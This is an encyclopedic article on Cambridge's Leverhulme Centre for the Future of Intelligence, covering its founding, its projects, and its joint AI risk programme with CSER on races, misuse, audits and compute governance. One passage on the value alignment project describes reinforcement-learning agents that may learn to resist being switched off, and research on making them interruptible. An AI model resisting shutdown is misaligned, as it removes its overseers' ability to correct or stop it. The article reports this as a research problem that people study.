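# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

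## What the centre is and how it was founded

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge whose members study the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Its staff come from fields as different as machine learning and literary studies, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, and some work at two partner institutions, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

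Two philosophers led the centre when it opened, and it is based in the university's School of Arts and Humanities. But the idea for it came from a neighbouring centre that studies threats to human survival. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, both already known for their work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, were among the heads of CFI's first partner teams. From the start, some of CFI's supporters wanted research on a possible catastrophe decades away, while others wanted research on AI as an issue for society at large.

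### The Trust's call and the Cambridge bid

In January 2015 the Leverhulme Trust opened a competition for a new kind of award, the Leverhulme Research Centre, without setting a topic. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years. It asked for bold and "disruptive" thinking that could change a field, and expected applicants to combine disciplines in new ways to study a subject that mattered to society. Each university could lead only one bid.

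Applicants found these terms hard to meet. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by someone who handled one university's applications, likens the call to a request for the Holy Grail. A centre had to have no equivalent anywhere in the world and also be "realistic". At least three groups at that university were planning to apply.

Cambridge worked under the same limit, so the AI proposal had to be the whole university's entry. The demand for novelty probably shaped its content too. Oxford had had an institute working on smarter-than-human AI since 2005, and Cambridge already had a centre for catastrophic risks, so another institute devoted only to catastrophe from AI would have been hard to present as the first of its kind. A centre that also covered law, politics, psychology and the philosophy of mind was easier to defend as new, though the founders might have chosen that breadth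 anyway.

The proposal took shape at two existing Cambridge centres, one of which was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recover. A war or an epidemic that kills millions falls outside the definition if the survivors can rebuild. Concern about such risks grew out of nuclear weapons, and *Existential Risk and Science Governance* traces it to scientists and writers of the Second World War generation, including Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. Russell wrote to Einstein that the bomb did not "exhaust the destructive possibilities of science". CSER's subjects include climate change, disease, warfare and new technology. It also studies AI because a machine far more capable than its makers might pursue aims that conflict with theirs, and they might be unable to stop it.

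The other centre was the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which had experience of building projects across disciplines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with the philosopher Huw Price, who said that a bid combining four universities and so many fields would have been impossible without CRASSH. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER credited both centres and said that CFI would work closely with CSER but be independent of it.

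The university announced the award on 3 December 2015. CFI was one of four winners. The others were centres for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials design at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Each could receive up to £10 million, for a possible total of £40 million. CSER had support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to found an AI-safety charity, whereas CFI's funding came from a general patron of scholarship that had compared its bid with proposals on subjects such as forensic science and climate change. CFI's founders had therefore persuaded people outside the AI-risk community that the subject deserved a decade of academic work.

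### Hub, spokes and posts

The founders designed CFI with a hub at Cambridge and spokes at three other universities. Cambridge would lead, and each spoke would have a team running a smaller part of the programme under a well-known researcher. At the hub, Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, became academic director. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning.

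Bostrom headed the Oxford spoke. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, part of the Oxford Martin School. In *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), the School called it the largest research institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, headed the spoke at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, headed the one at Berkeley. The Oxford spoke no longer exists, but the other two remain.

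CFI was small for its ambitions. Its grant averaged about £1 million a year across four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts (fixed-term jobs for researchers who have finished a doctorate), most of them starting around April 2017. In August 2016 Stuart Russell, who led one of CFI's spokes, launched his own Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that its main funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, had given it $5,555,550. That was more than a third of the just over $15 million that CFI had for all its sites over ten years. CFI could not hope to outspend its partners, but it could connect them and pay for the philosophers and social scientists whom AI-safety donors were less likely to fund.

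A grant-funded centre like this one begins with a sum of money and an end date, whereas a university department teaches degrees, has permanent academic posts and draws on the university's regular income. The university employs the centre's staff, provides the rooms and accounts to the funder for the spending, but most of the research jobs last only as long as the grant. Senior members usually hold a permanent chair elsewhere in the university, as Price did in philosophy and Ghahramani in engineering.

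The Leverhulme money was CFI's core grant, which paid for the centre itself. For further work, the researchers had to win grants from other funders, each with its own subject and deadline. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged the problem on the day of the award, when he wrote that the founders would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the ten-year grant.

Price's first priority was to find an executive director, whom he expected to start in October 2016. Stephen Cave started early, on 4 July. Cave had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had taught there before he joined the British Foreign Office, where he oversaw international negotiations and served at the embassy in Berlin. He had also written a popular book on immortality. Price told the University of Cambridge (2016) that he valued Cave's international experience most, because countries would have to discuss AI together. Cave's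 background in philosophy and diplomacy, rather than computer science, suited a centre that hoped to influence governments. He is now academic director, and Rachel Adams has taken over as executive director (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Dr Rachel Adams*). CFI is now part of that institute, a larger Cambridge body.

### What the founders told two audiences

People who work on AI often sort its dangers by time. Near-term concerns are harms from systems already in use or soon to be, such as biased hiring tools, loss of privacy and manipulation campaigns. Long-term concerns are harms people expect from much more capable AI, or effects that would last for generations, with existential risk as the extreme case. When the founders announced CFI, they varied the emphasis on near-term and long-term concerns for different readers.

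Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for people who already worked on AI risk or supported those who did. The Future of Life Institute published his notice. The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In January 2015 it had held a conference in Puerto Rico where researchers agreed on an agenda for safe and beneficial AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented CFI as a continuation of it. The centre would have the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", with a broader remit than CSER's, which he summed up as catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). His one example of a near-term topic was lethal autonomous weapons. He thanked Elon Musk, who had put $10 million into AI-safety grants that year. He also stressed jobs, arguing that ten years of secure funding would help turn the study of AI risk into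 a field where talented people could expect to spend a career.

The public announcement was more even-handed. The University of Cambridge (2015) said that CFI would bring together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to explore the "opportunities and challenges" of AI, "both short and long term". It mentioned CRASSH but not Musk, Puerto Rico or superintelligence. In his own part of the notice to the risk community, Ó hÉigeartaigh named only CSER as the place where the proposal began.

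The contrast is easy to overstate. Most of the public release concerns machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and it includes Stephen Hawking's remark that their arrival would probably be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. It doesn't mention bias, privacy or unemployment. Ó hÉigeartaigh also promises in the release that CFI would set CSER's concerns about high-level AI in a broader context. The Future of Life Institute printed the release below his notice, so its readers could compare the two.

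Ó hÉigeartaigh's version makes long-term safety the core and everything else an addition to it, while the public version gives opportunities, risks, the next few years and the far future the same standing. Only a supporter who relied on Ó hÉigeartaigh's version would have had grounds to complain later that the centre had drifted into other subjects.

The funder and the Oxford partners held views closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's. The Trust told its grant-holders that Price would develop a new research field on the long-term impacts of AI. Bostrom said the money would allow his institute to expand its own research.

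By the week of the launch, the public description of the centre had shifted towards present-day issues. The University of Cambridge (2016) wrote that CFI would be the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". Its examples were the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effect of AI on democracy, any of which a researcher could work on without taking a view on superintelligence.

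Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* gives his speech in full. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory exceed human intelligence. He warned of autonomous weapons, new means for "the few to oppress the many", economic disruption, and an AI with a will of its own that conflicted with ours. CFI also invited Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research who sat on the advisory board, to speak at the opening. She thought the grave dangers came from people using AI uncritically despite its limitations.

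### The first projects

CFI began with seven projects in a three-year first phase. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six of them, taken from the centre's website. The seventh was probably Trust and Transparency, which the university mentioned at the launch.

The project closest to Ó hÉigeartaigh's description dealt with long-term safety in a strict technical sense. Its subject was the value alignment problem, Stuart Russell's name for the question of how to give an AI system goals that lead to good results from a human point of view. According to CFI's *Value Alignment Problem*, Bostrom's institute and the Berkeley centre, both outside Cambridge, led the project, which included two lines of work at Oxford. Both concerned reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.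 Such an agent may learn to resist being switched off, because it collects no reward once it is off. The Oxford researchers looked for ways to make agents "interruptible", meaning that they would not resist. They also studied agents that incur a penalty for seeing their reward, and so have to work out when feedback is worth having.

In Kinds of Intelligence, researchers compared machines with humans and other animals. The philosopher Marta Halina directed the work, and her colleagues included the psychologist Lucy Cheke, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and, from Imperial, Shanahan. They started from the view that nobody had a satisfactory definition of intelligence, natural or artificial. According to the University of Cambridge, they hoped to map the range of possible minds and so improve forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).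 The university's page lists the Templeton World Charity Foundation as a second funder.

The project led its members towards AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably and with what risks. Researchers usually score and compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. A score does not show which underlying ability produced the result, or whether the system could manage a task that looks slightly different. *Mapping Intelligence*, a 2017 paper, addresses the wider question of how to catalogue, evaluate and compare very different systems. Its many authors included Price, Halina, Cheke, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo.

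Those who worked on autonomous weapons wanted to bring people worried about military AI together with experts in international law and the history of arms control. United Nations talks on the subject moved to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. The law has long dealt with the delegation of decisions, but always to human beings, alone or in institutions. CFI's *Autonomous Weapons* connects the topic to the general legal question of whether anyone should delegate an irreversible decision to something else. The same page also describes military demand as an incentive to build high-level AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had given weapons as his example of a near-term challenge, but this link to high-level AI means they don't fit neatly into the usual division between near-term and long-term challenges.

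The project on policy and responsible innovation began from the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, in which researchers and company leaders called for work on AI's benefits to society as well as its power. The project's organisers were hopeful about a safety culture in the industry, though according to CFI's *Policy and Responsible Innovation*, similar efforts in other technologies had mixed results. The organisers proposed to study those earlier cases and ask how company leaders could weigh commercial duties against long-term ones.

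Agents and Persons was the most purely philosophical of the projects, and CFI's *Agents and Persons* sets out four strands:

- what companies and nations, as agents that are not individual humans, can teach us about machine agents
- whether AI systems will always be tools, or whether some will be persons with interests and rights
- what capable AI will do to people's own sense of being persons
- whether an AI that can rewrite its own software would keep its original goals

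Of these questions, the project classed the future of work as short-term and the importance of agency to human wellbeing as a longer-term worry. It treated the personhood of machines as a long-term issue that might matter sooner, because the answer affects safety strategy. A tool may be easier to control, while a machine built as a moral agent might look after human interests better. The last strand is connected to value alignment, because a method that gives a system good goals is of little use if the system later changes them.

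In Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence, another of the original seven projects, philosophers of science examined the value judgements that can guide or bias research on intelligence. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, led the remaining project, Trust and Transparency, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). The project dealt with systems whose decisions people can understand and have reason to trust.

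Overall, the seven were closer to Cambridge's public description of the centre than to Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Only value alignment and one strand of Agents and Persons dealt with the technical problem of keeping very advanced AI safe. Most of the rest dealt with questions of law, policy, psychology and philosophy, only some of which were motivated by long-term risk.

### From projects to programmes

The number of projects soon grew to ten, including work on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an article for philosophers of science, Price explained that each project had an academic leader and that most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. He called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, because each gave researchers in some other field a reason to start thinking about AI. Price wanted to recruit disciplines,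 and ten small projects could reach more of them than two large ones. This may be the best explanation of why the early programme was so scattered.

CFI later replaced this structure with a few larger programmes. Several project leaders in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects* have terms that run from 2016 to March 2020, which suggests that much of the first structure ended around then. An undated list from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has five programmes:

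| Programme | Aim |
|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | To study the nature of intelligence in machines, humans and other animals |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) | To find out how the long-term development of AI can be safe and beneficial |
| AI: Narratives and Justice | To understand the cultures that shape AI, and the consequences for diversity and social justice |
| AI: Trust and Society | To examine the effects of present AI systems on fairness, accountability and democracy |
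| AI: Innovation and Praxis | To develop tools and methods for making beneficial AI, and to explore its use in creative work |

Only Kinds of Intelligence kept its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh had put long-term safety at the core of the whole centre, but it became the stated aim of one of five programmes, AI:FAR, which CFI runs jointly with CSER.

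## The AI risk programme shared with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Researchers at AI:FAR, the programme that CFI shares with CSER, try to identify developments in AI that could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society and to find ways to steer those effects. They also work with governments, companies and civil society groups to put the resulting policies into practice. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, they prefer measures that would help in many different futures. Independent checks on AI companies, for example, would be useful whether the main danger turned out to be a biased product or a system that people could no longer control.

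The programme's expectations about timing have changed. According to CFI's *Safety, security and risk*, many of the most transformative effects of AI "remain decades in the future". The newest work on that page dates from 2021. A later version of the text, AI:FAR's *Safety, security and risk*, omits this sentence and refers to catastrophic risks from expected advances in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. According to AI:FAR's *Research themes*, the team's work is now "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that develop them. Earlier topics included pandemic response, defence and agriculture.

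### Separate centres, shared people

The two centres are formally separate. Cave and Adams direct CFI, and Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, directs CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*.

The people who built CFI had come from CSER. Huw Price had co-founded CSER in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was its executive director while he helped to set up CFI. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, he replied (as Sean_o_h) to a review of research organisations in the field and explained why CSER had published little at first. Its first postdoctoral researcher had started only in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016, and getting CFI running took "considerable CSER leadership time (mine in particular)" throughout 2016 and 2017.

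Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CSER to benefit, because CFI would lead to more research on AI safety, strategy and governance. He added that CFI also worked separately on near-term subjects. In effect, CSER accepted a slower start to help create CFI, which would only partly share its purpose.

An earlier comment by Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests why he thought this worthwhile. He wanted people who cared about existential risk to work in mainstream fields such as international relations, and expected that spreading this concern across disciplines and places would eventually matter more than expanding "dedicated thought bubbles" at Oxford and elsewhere. CSER's recruitment had encouraged him. Its ten best applicants in one early round came in roughly equal numbers from the existential-risk community, ordinary academic advertising and specialist networks outside that community, and he thought everyone it hired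 was new to the subject. CFI, with its philosophers and psychologists, could take the same approach further.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later moved his main work to CFI, where he is associate director for research strategy. Several colleagues also worked across the two centres. Jess Whittlestone, a CFI researcher from 2018 to 2021, led a project based at both, according to the Trust & Technology Initiative, a Cambridge research network. Whittlestone wanted to know how "intermediate" advances, short of human-level AI, might still have extreme and lasting effects. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, co-chairs a project on the global politics of AI with Kerry McInerney. LCFI's *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists that project under both AI:FAR and the programme on narratives and justice.

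The centres also share credit for the programme's work. AI:FAR's safety work includes a CSER project, funded by the Future of Life Institute, on the risks of different kinds of artificial general intelligence. In a summary of AI:FAR papers, CSER calls them "some of CSER's research" and mentions a joint team from the two centres that won second prize in a Future of Life Institute contest for imagining future worlds. The centres are therefore much more clearly separate in their management than in their research on AI risk.

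### The language of an AI race

In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the executive directors of CFI and CSER, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Politicians and company leaders had begun to describe AI as a race that one country or firm would win. Some of the competition was real, as companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what harm could come from such a race, and from merely talking about one.

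They thought talk of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing, because people who believe they are about to lose have little patience for a slow public discussion of what AI should be for. An actual race would add pressure to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. If somebody won, the winner might gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that describing AI development as a race could start one, because a government that hears its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may then do the same. They urged researchers to use the metaphor carefully and to present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone. Their paper won the best paper prize at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society.

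A government arguably gains nothing by denying that a rival is racing if it really is, so it matters how often such beliefs are right. Belfield took up this question in the 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?*. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb for fear of a German one, but Germany never came close to building it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, believed around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. Belfield picked these cases because the belief was false, so they show that well-informed people can make this mistake but not how often they do.

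Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, helped to develop *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and companies building ever more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe usually took cooperation. Players may well learn something from the game, but its results are weak evidence about real governments because the designers' own ideas about races shaped the rules.

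Governments still thought in terms of a race after the paper was published. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, largely to limit China's military use of AI, and both countries continued to treat leadership in AI as a national goal. The paper's influence is easier to see in Cambridge, where Belfield and Avin kept working on the question.

### Malicious uses of AI

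Only Cambridge researchers wrote the paper on races, but large groups from many institutions produced the programme's other best-known works. The first, also from 2018, was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Avin. They had run a workshop on the subject in Oxford in February 2017. CSER lists 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI and later head of its rival Anthropic.

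The authors looked at threats to digital, physical and political security over the next few years, and made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse.
- AI researchers should accept that their work can serve harmful as well as good ends, let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
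- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, above all computer security.
- More kinds of people and experts should take part in the discussion.

The most disputed part concerned openness. AI researchers were used to publishing their methods and often their programs. Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggested that the field explore alternatives, such as assessing risks before publication or sharing some results only with trusted groups, but they did not propose a general rule. Openness helps attackers, but it also helps defenders find weaknesses and lets outsiders check what powerful companies are doing.

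In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. The company held back the full version for fear of misuse and released the program in stages until November. The report had discussed a similar approach, and Brundage and his co-author Jack Clark were by then both working on policy at OpenAI. The report therefore probably had some influence, though the company might have done the same without it. Also in 2019, Whittlestone and the technologist Aviv Ovadya wrote two papers on the tension between openness and caution, including one on possible release practices for research on synthetic media (artificial images, video and sound).

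Four of the 26 authors came from the programme or CSER: Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield and the philosopher SJ Beard. CFI had not hired any of them as specialists for its own projects. The workshop took place four months after CFI opened, so CSER would probably have helped write this report even if CFI had never existed.

### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 dozens of companies and other organisations had published principles for ethical AI that promised fairness, safety or respect for privacy, but outsiders usually could not tell whether they kept those promises. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and 57 colleagues asked how developers could make claims that others could verify. For example, a general claim that a system is safe is hard to test, but an auditor who can see a company's records can check whether it has fixed every fault found by an independent team.

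The authors examined ten ways to help with this, in three groups:

| Type | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Audits by third parties; "red teams" that attack a system to find its faults; payments to people who report bias or safety problems; shared records of AI incidents |
| Software | Records of how developers built and used a system; methods for understanding how it reaches its results; techniques that protect personal data during training |
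| Hardware | Secure chips for AI; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; more computing power for academics |

The mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor needs good records, for example, and a university researcher can't check a company's results without access to similar machines.

Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI, and AI:FAR names Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh as its contributors. At least two others, Adrian Weller and Elizabeth Seger, had Cambridge ties. Weller led CFI's early work on trust and transparency, and Seger was then a doctoral student. Seger, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a 2020 report on "epistemic security", a society's ability to make decisions based on reliable information.

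The Cambridge researchers had a larger part in the follow-up paper, *Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI*, published in *Science* in 2021. Avin was the first author and Belfield the second. With ten colleagues, including Weller, they argued that ethical principles set out what developers should do but often not how to do it. They selected practical mechanisms from the longer report and explained how the resulting information could help customers choose between products, employees decide where to work, and investors and regulators tell careful companies from careless ones.

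Many of these ideas have since become ordinary practice. Large AI companies employ red teams, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them for weaknesses and report serious incidents. Not all of the credit belongs to this work, because most of the mechanisms already existed in computer security, aviation or finance. It brought them together and adapted them to AI when most of the debate was about principles.

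The request for academic computing power reached British policymakers more directly. In 2022 Whittlestone, Avin and Clark were among those who submitted evidence to the government's Future of Compute Review, chaired by Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's first deputy director. In 2023 his panel recommended a large increase in the computing power available to British AI researchers. Many scientists wanted the same thing, so the programme's submission was probably one of many that asked for it.

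### Computing power as a means of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024, focuses on computing power, or "compute". CSER lists 19 authors, beginning with Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Belfield. The others include Avin, Weller and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle.

Building an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas large-scale computing depends on physical chips. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues gave four reasons why this makes it a good point for governments to intervene:

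- Large data centres use so much electricity and equipment that others can detect them.
- A seller can refuse to supply a chip, and nobody can copy one as they could a file.
- Officials can count chips and measure what they can do.
- Very few companies can design or make the most advanced ones.

Governments could use this to find out who is building powerful systems, perhaps with an international register of AI chips. They could also change who gets computing power, for instance by subsidising research in the public interest. And they could enforce rules by cutting off those who break them or by building limits into the chips.

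The paper also warns that monitoring may invade privacy, and that whoever controls the supply of chips gains power that they could abuse. It recommends exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting privacy and reviewing the rules regularly. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer chips. A threshold that catches the most capable systems today may miss equally capable ones a few years later.

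Some governments had already acted on similar ideas. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and in December negotiators for the European Union agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties. The report therefore explained and criticised a policy already under way. The Cambridge contribution had roots in work from 2022, when Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua wrote about competition law and the supply chain for AI hardware, from chip design to cloud services.

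This report is in some tension with the paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The features that let governments hold AI developers to safety rules also let one country deny chips to another, as the United States had done with China. A rival country can see a measure designed for safety as a move in a race. The report and the paper are most compatible if rival countries agree on the controls, which is much harder to arrange than a ban by one of them.

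### Research priorities, company promises and China

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference held in Singapore that April. The organisers included Stuart Russell, who had led CFI's Berkeley spoke, his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Chinese scholars Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. *The Singapore Consensus* divides the field into development, which covers building trustworthy systems; assessment, which covers measuring their risks; and control, which covers monitoring systems and intervening once people are using them. Work in all three areas is meant to provide several layers of protection, so that a fault in one needn't lead to disaster.

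The participants agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid. Rival countries can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, because each wants its own systems to be reliable. The consensus does not bind any government or company. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of very many contributors.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with 13 co-authors, examines whether an independent reviewer could establish that a company follows its own safety framework. Such a framework is a company's set of rules for testing its most advanced models and deciding what to do if they prove dangerous. A review may make the company more careful and reassure outsiders, but it costs money, puts secrets at risk and can damage the company's reputation. The paper describes minimal, more ambitious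 and comprehensive versions of each practical choice, including who should do the review, what they should see and how much they should publish.

This expands on the third-party audits in the 2020 report. An important limit is that the reviewer compares a company's conduct with rules the company wrote itself, so a firm with a strict framework might fail and look worse than one that easily passed a review against a weak framework. These reviews would work better if someone outside the company also judged the framework.

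The third piece of recent work deals with cooperation between China and the West. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and three colleagues, one of them Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West owes more to misunderstanding, and less to deep disagreement about values, than people suppose. They added that countries can cooperate without agreeing on everything, and can settle on the same practical rule for different reasons. The paper recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers and building joint research agendas.

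Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have worked together for more than five years, even as relations between China and the United States over technology became much worse. AI:FAR's *Academic papers* lists two reports by them from 2025, one in April on governing AI for sustainable development and one in November on a global framework for AI safety and governance. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government, published both. This gives the work a better chance of reaching Chinese officials than an article in a Western journal would have, but it may also make it harder for them to criticise Chinese policy.

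### Advice to governments

The programme's researchers have also advised governments directly. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative, they have made recommendations to British, European Union and United Nations bodies. LCFI reports that in 2019 Belfield and Avin drew on the report on malicious uses when they advised the European Commission's expert group on AI. Members of the programme later responded to the Commission's white paper on AI and to its draft AI Act. They also sent evidence to British inquiries on online targeting, defence procurement and planning for extreme risks, and to the American agency that sets technical standards.

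Their clearest success in getting their ideas heard came in 2019. Luke Kemp of CSER and six co-authors had submitted a proposal for the international governance of AI to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. The organisers chose it and five others from 108 submissions for a public meeting on the subject, where Belfield presented it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing as Sean_o_h, reported that CSER had produced briefs for the House of Lords, at its request, on the future effects of AI, forecasting, and AI safety and existential risk. He also described a meeting in The Hague where he and Price, representing CSER, worked with Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute on the long-term safety section of guidance from the IEEE, a large professional body for engineers. He was confident that the section would have been "terrible" without such people there.

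Most of this shows that officials had access to the programme's ideas, not that they used them. Governments receive hundreds of responses to a consultation and seldom explain which ones changed a law. Two studies from 2025 come closer to practical use. John Burden, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and others wrote them for a European Union collection of outside research on the AI Act. In one they proposed a way to categorise general-purpose models, and in the other they asked when a modified model's behaviour has changed enough that it should count as a new model. The answer can determine which legal duties a company takes on when it adapts somebody else's model. Both studies drew on the centre's research on AI evaluation.

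### Who runs and pays for AI:FAR

AI:FAR was still part of CFI in 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as an associate director and programme director at CFI. Avin remains at CSER. Burden, whom CFI once labelled a CSER researcher, now appears among CFI's staff. Whittlestone and some others have left. The programme's publication list ends with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report of November 2025.

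The Leverhulme core grant supported CFI's side of the programme, and private donors interested in existential risk have paid for some of the rest. In 2024 a panel recommended a $280,000 grant to the University of Cambridge for AI:FAR's general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund advises Tallinn on his donations, so the money came from one of CSER's founders.

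Twelve panel members judged the applications in three groups, and each estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation. The six members of the main group, who gave large sums to well-known AI-safety organisations, recommended nothing for AI:FAR, as did the three who paid special attention to freedom. Surprisingly for a programme about long-term risk, $233,000 of the total came from the three whom the fund had asked to think about fairness. The other $47,000 came from a calculated average of all twelve. The fairness group's support may reflect the breadth of AI:FAR's work. The main group's zero means that its members saw better uses for extra money, not necessarily that they had a low opinion of the programme.

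The award was about 1.5% of what the panel recommended that year. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the twelve judges, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant for AI:FAR. This may be because of a conflict of interest, or because the programme did not apply. It is unclear who pays for most of the programme's work in 2026, when the ten-year Leverhulme grant ends.

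### What the partnership added

The programme's publication list, which has 38 academic papers dated from 2018 to 2021, gives a rough idea of how often researchers at the two centres wrote together. In that period CFI's website marked Avin and Burden as CSER researchers, but not Hernández-Orallo or Whittlestone. Only five of the papers have an author from each pair, and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote all five. The five are mostly technical and cover subjects such as how an AI system's generality affects people's control over it.

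The number of joint papers depends heavily on how one counts Ó hÉigeartaigh. If he belongs to both centres, and all his papers are therefore joint, the number rises from five to 15. Belfield would cause a similar problem, since both centres have claimed him. The list also omits the 2018 paper on races, perhaps the best example of joint work, which the heads of the two centres wrote together.

Cambridge authors were a minority in all the large collaborations. The table includes one more example, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), in which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

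| Work | Authors | Known Cambridge authors |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses (2018) | 26 | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield, Beard |
| Verifiable claims (2020) | 59 | Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Weller, Seger |
| *Science* article (2021) | 12 | Avin, Belfield, Weller |
| Model evaluation (2023) | 21 | Avin |
| Computing power (2024) | 19 | Belfield, Avin, Weller, Coyle |
| Third-party reviews (2025) | 14 | Ó hÉigeartaigh; also Christoph Winter, at CFI by 2026 |

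Such a list shows little about how much each person did. Avin led or co-led three of these projects, while others may have contributed only a few paragraphs or comments. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored a 2023 paper on whether companies should release powerful AI models for anyone to use, and said in a discussion of it that the lead author had done "lots and lots of work". He also accepted a critic's complaint about the quality of the research on biological risks that the paper cited. People who sign a paper with many authors lend their institution's reputation to all of it, including the parts they didn't write.

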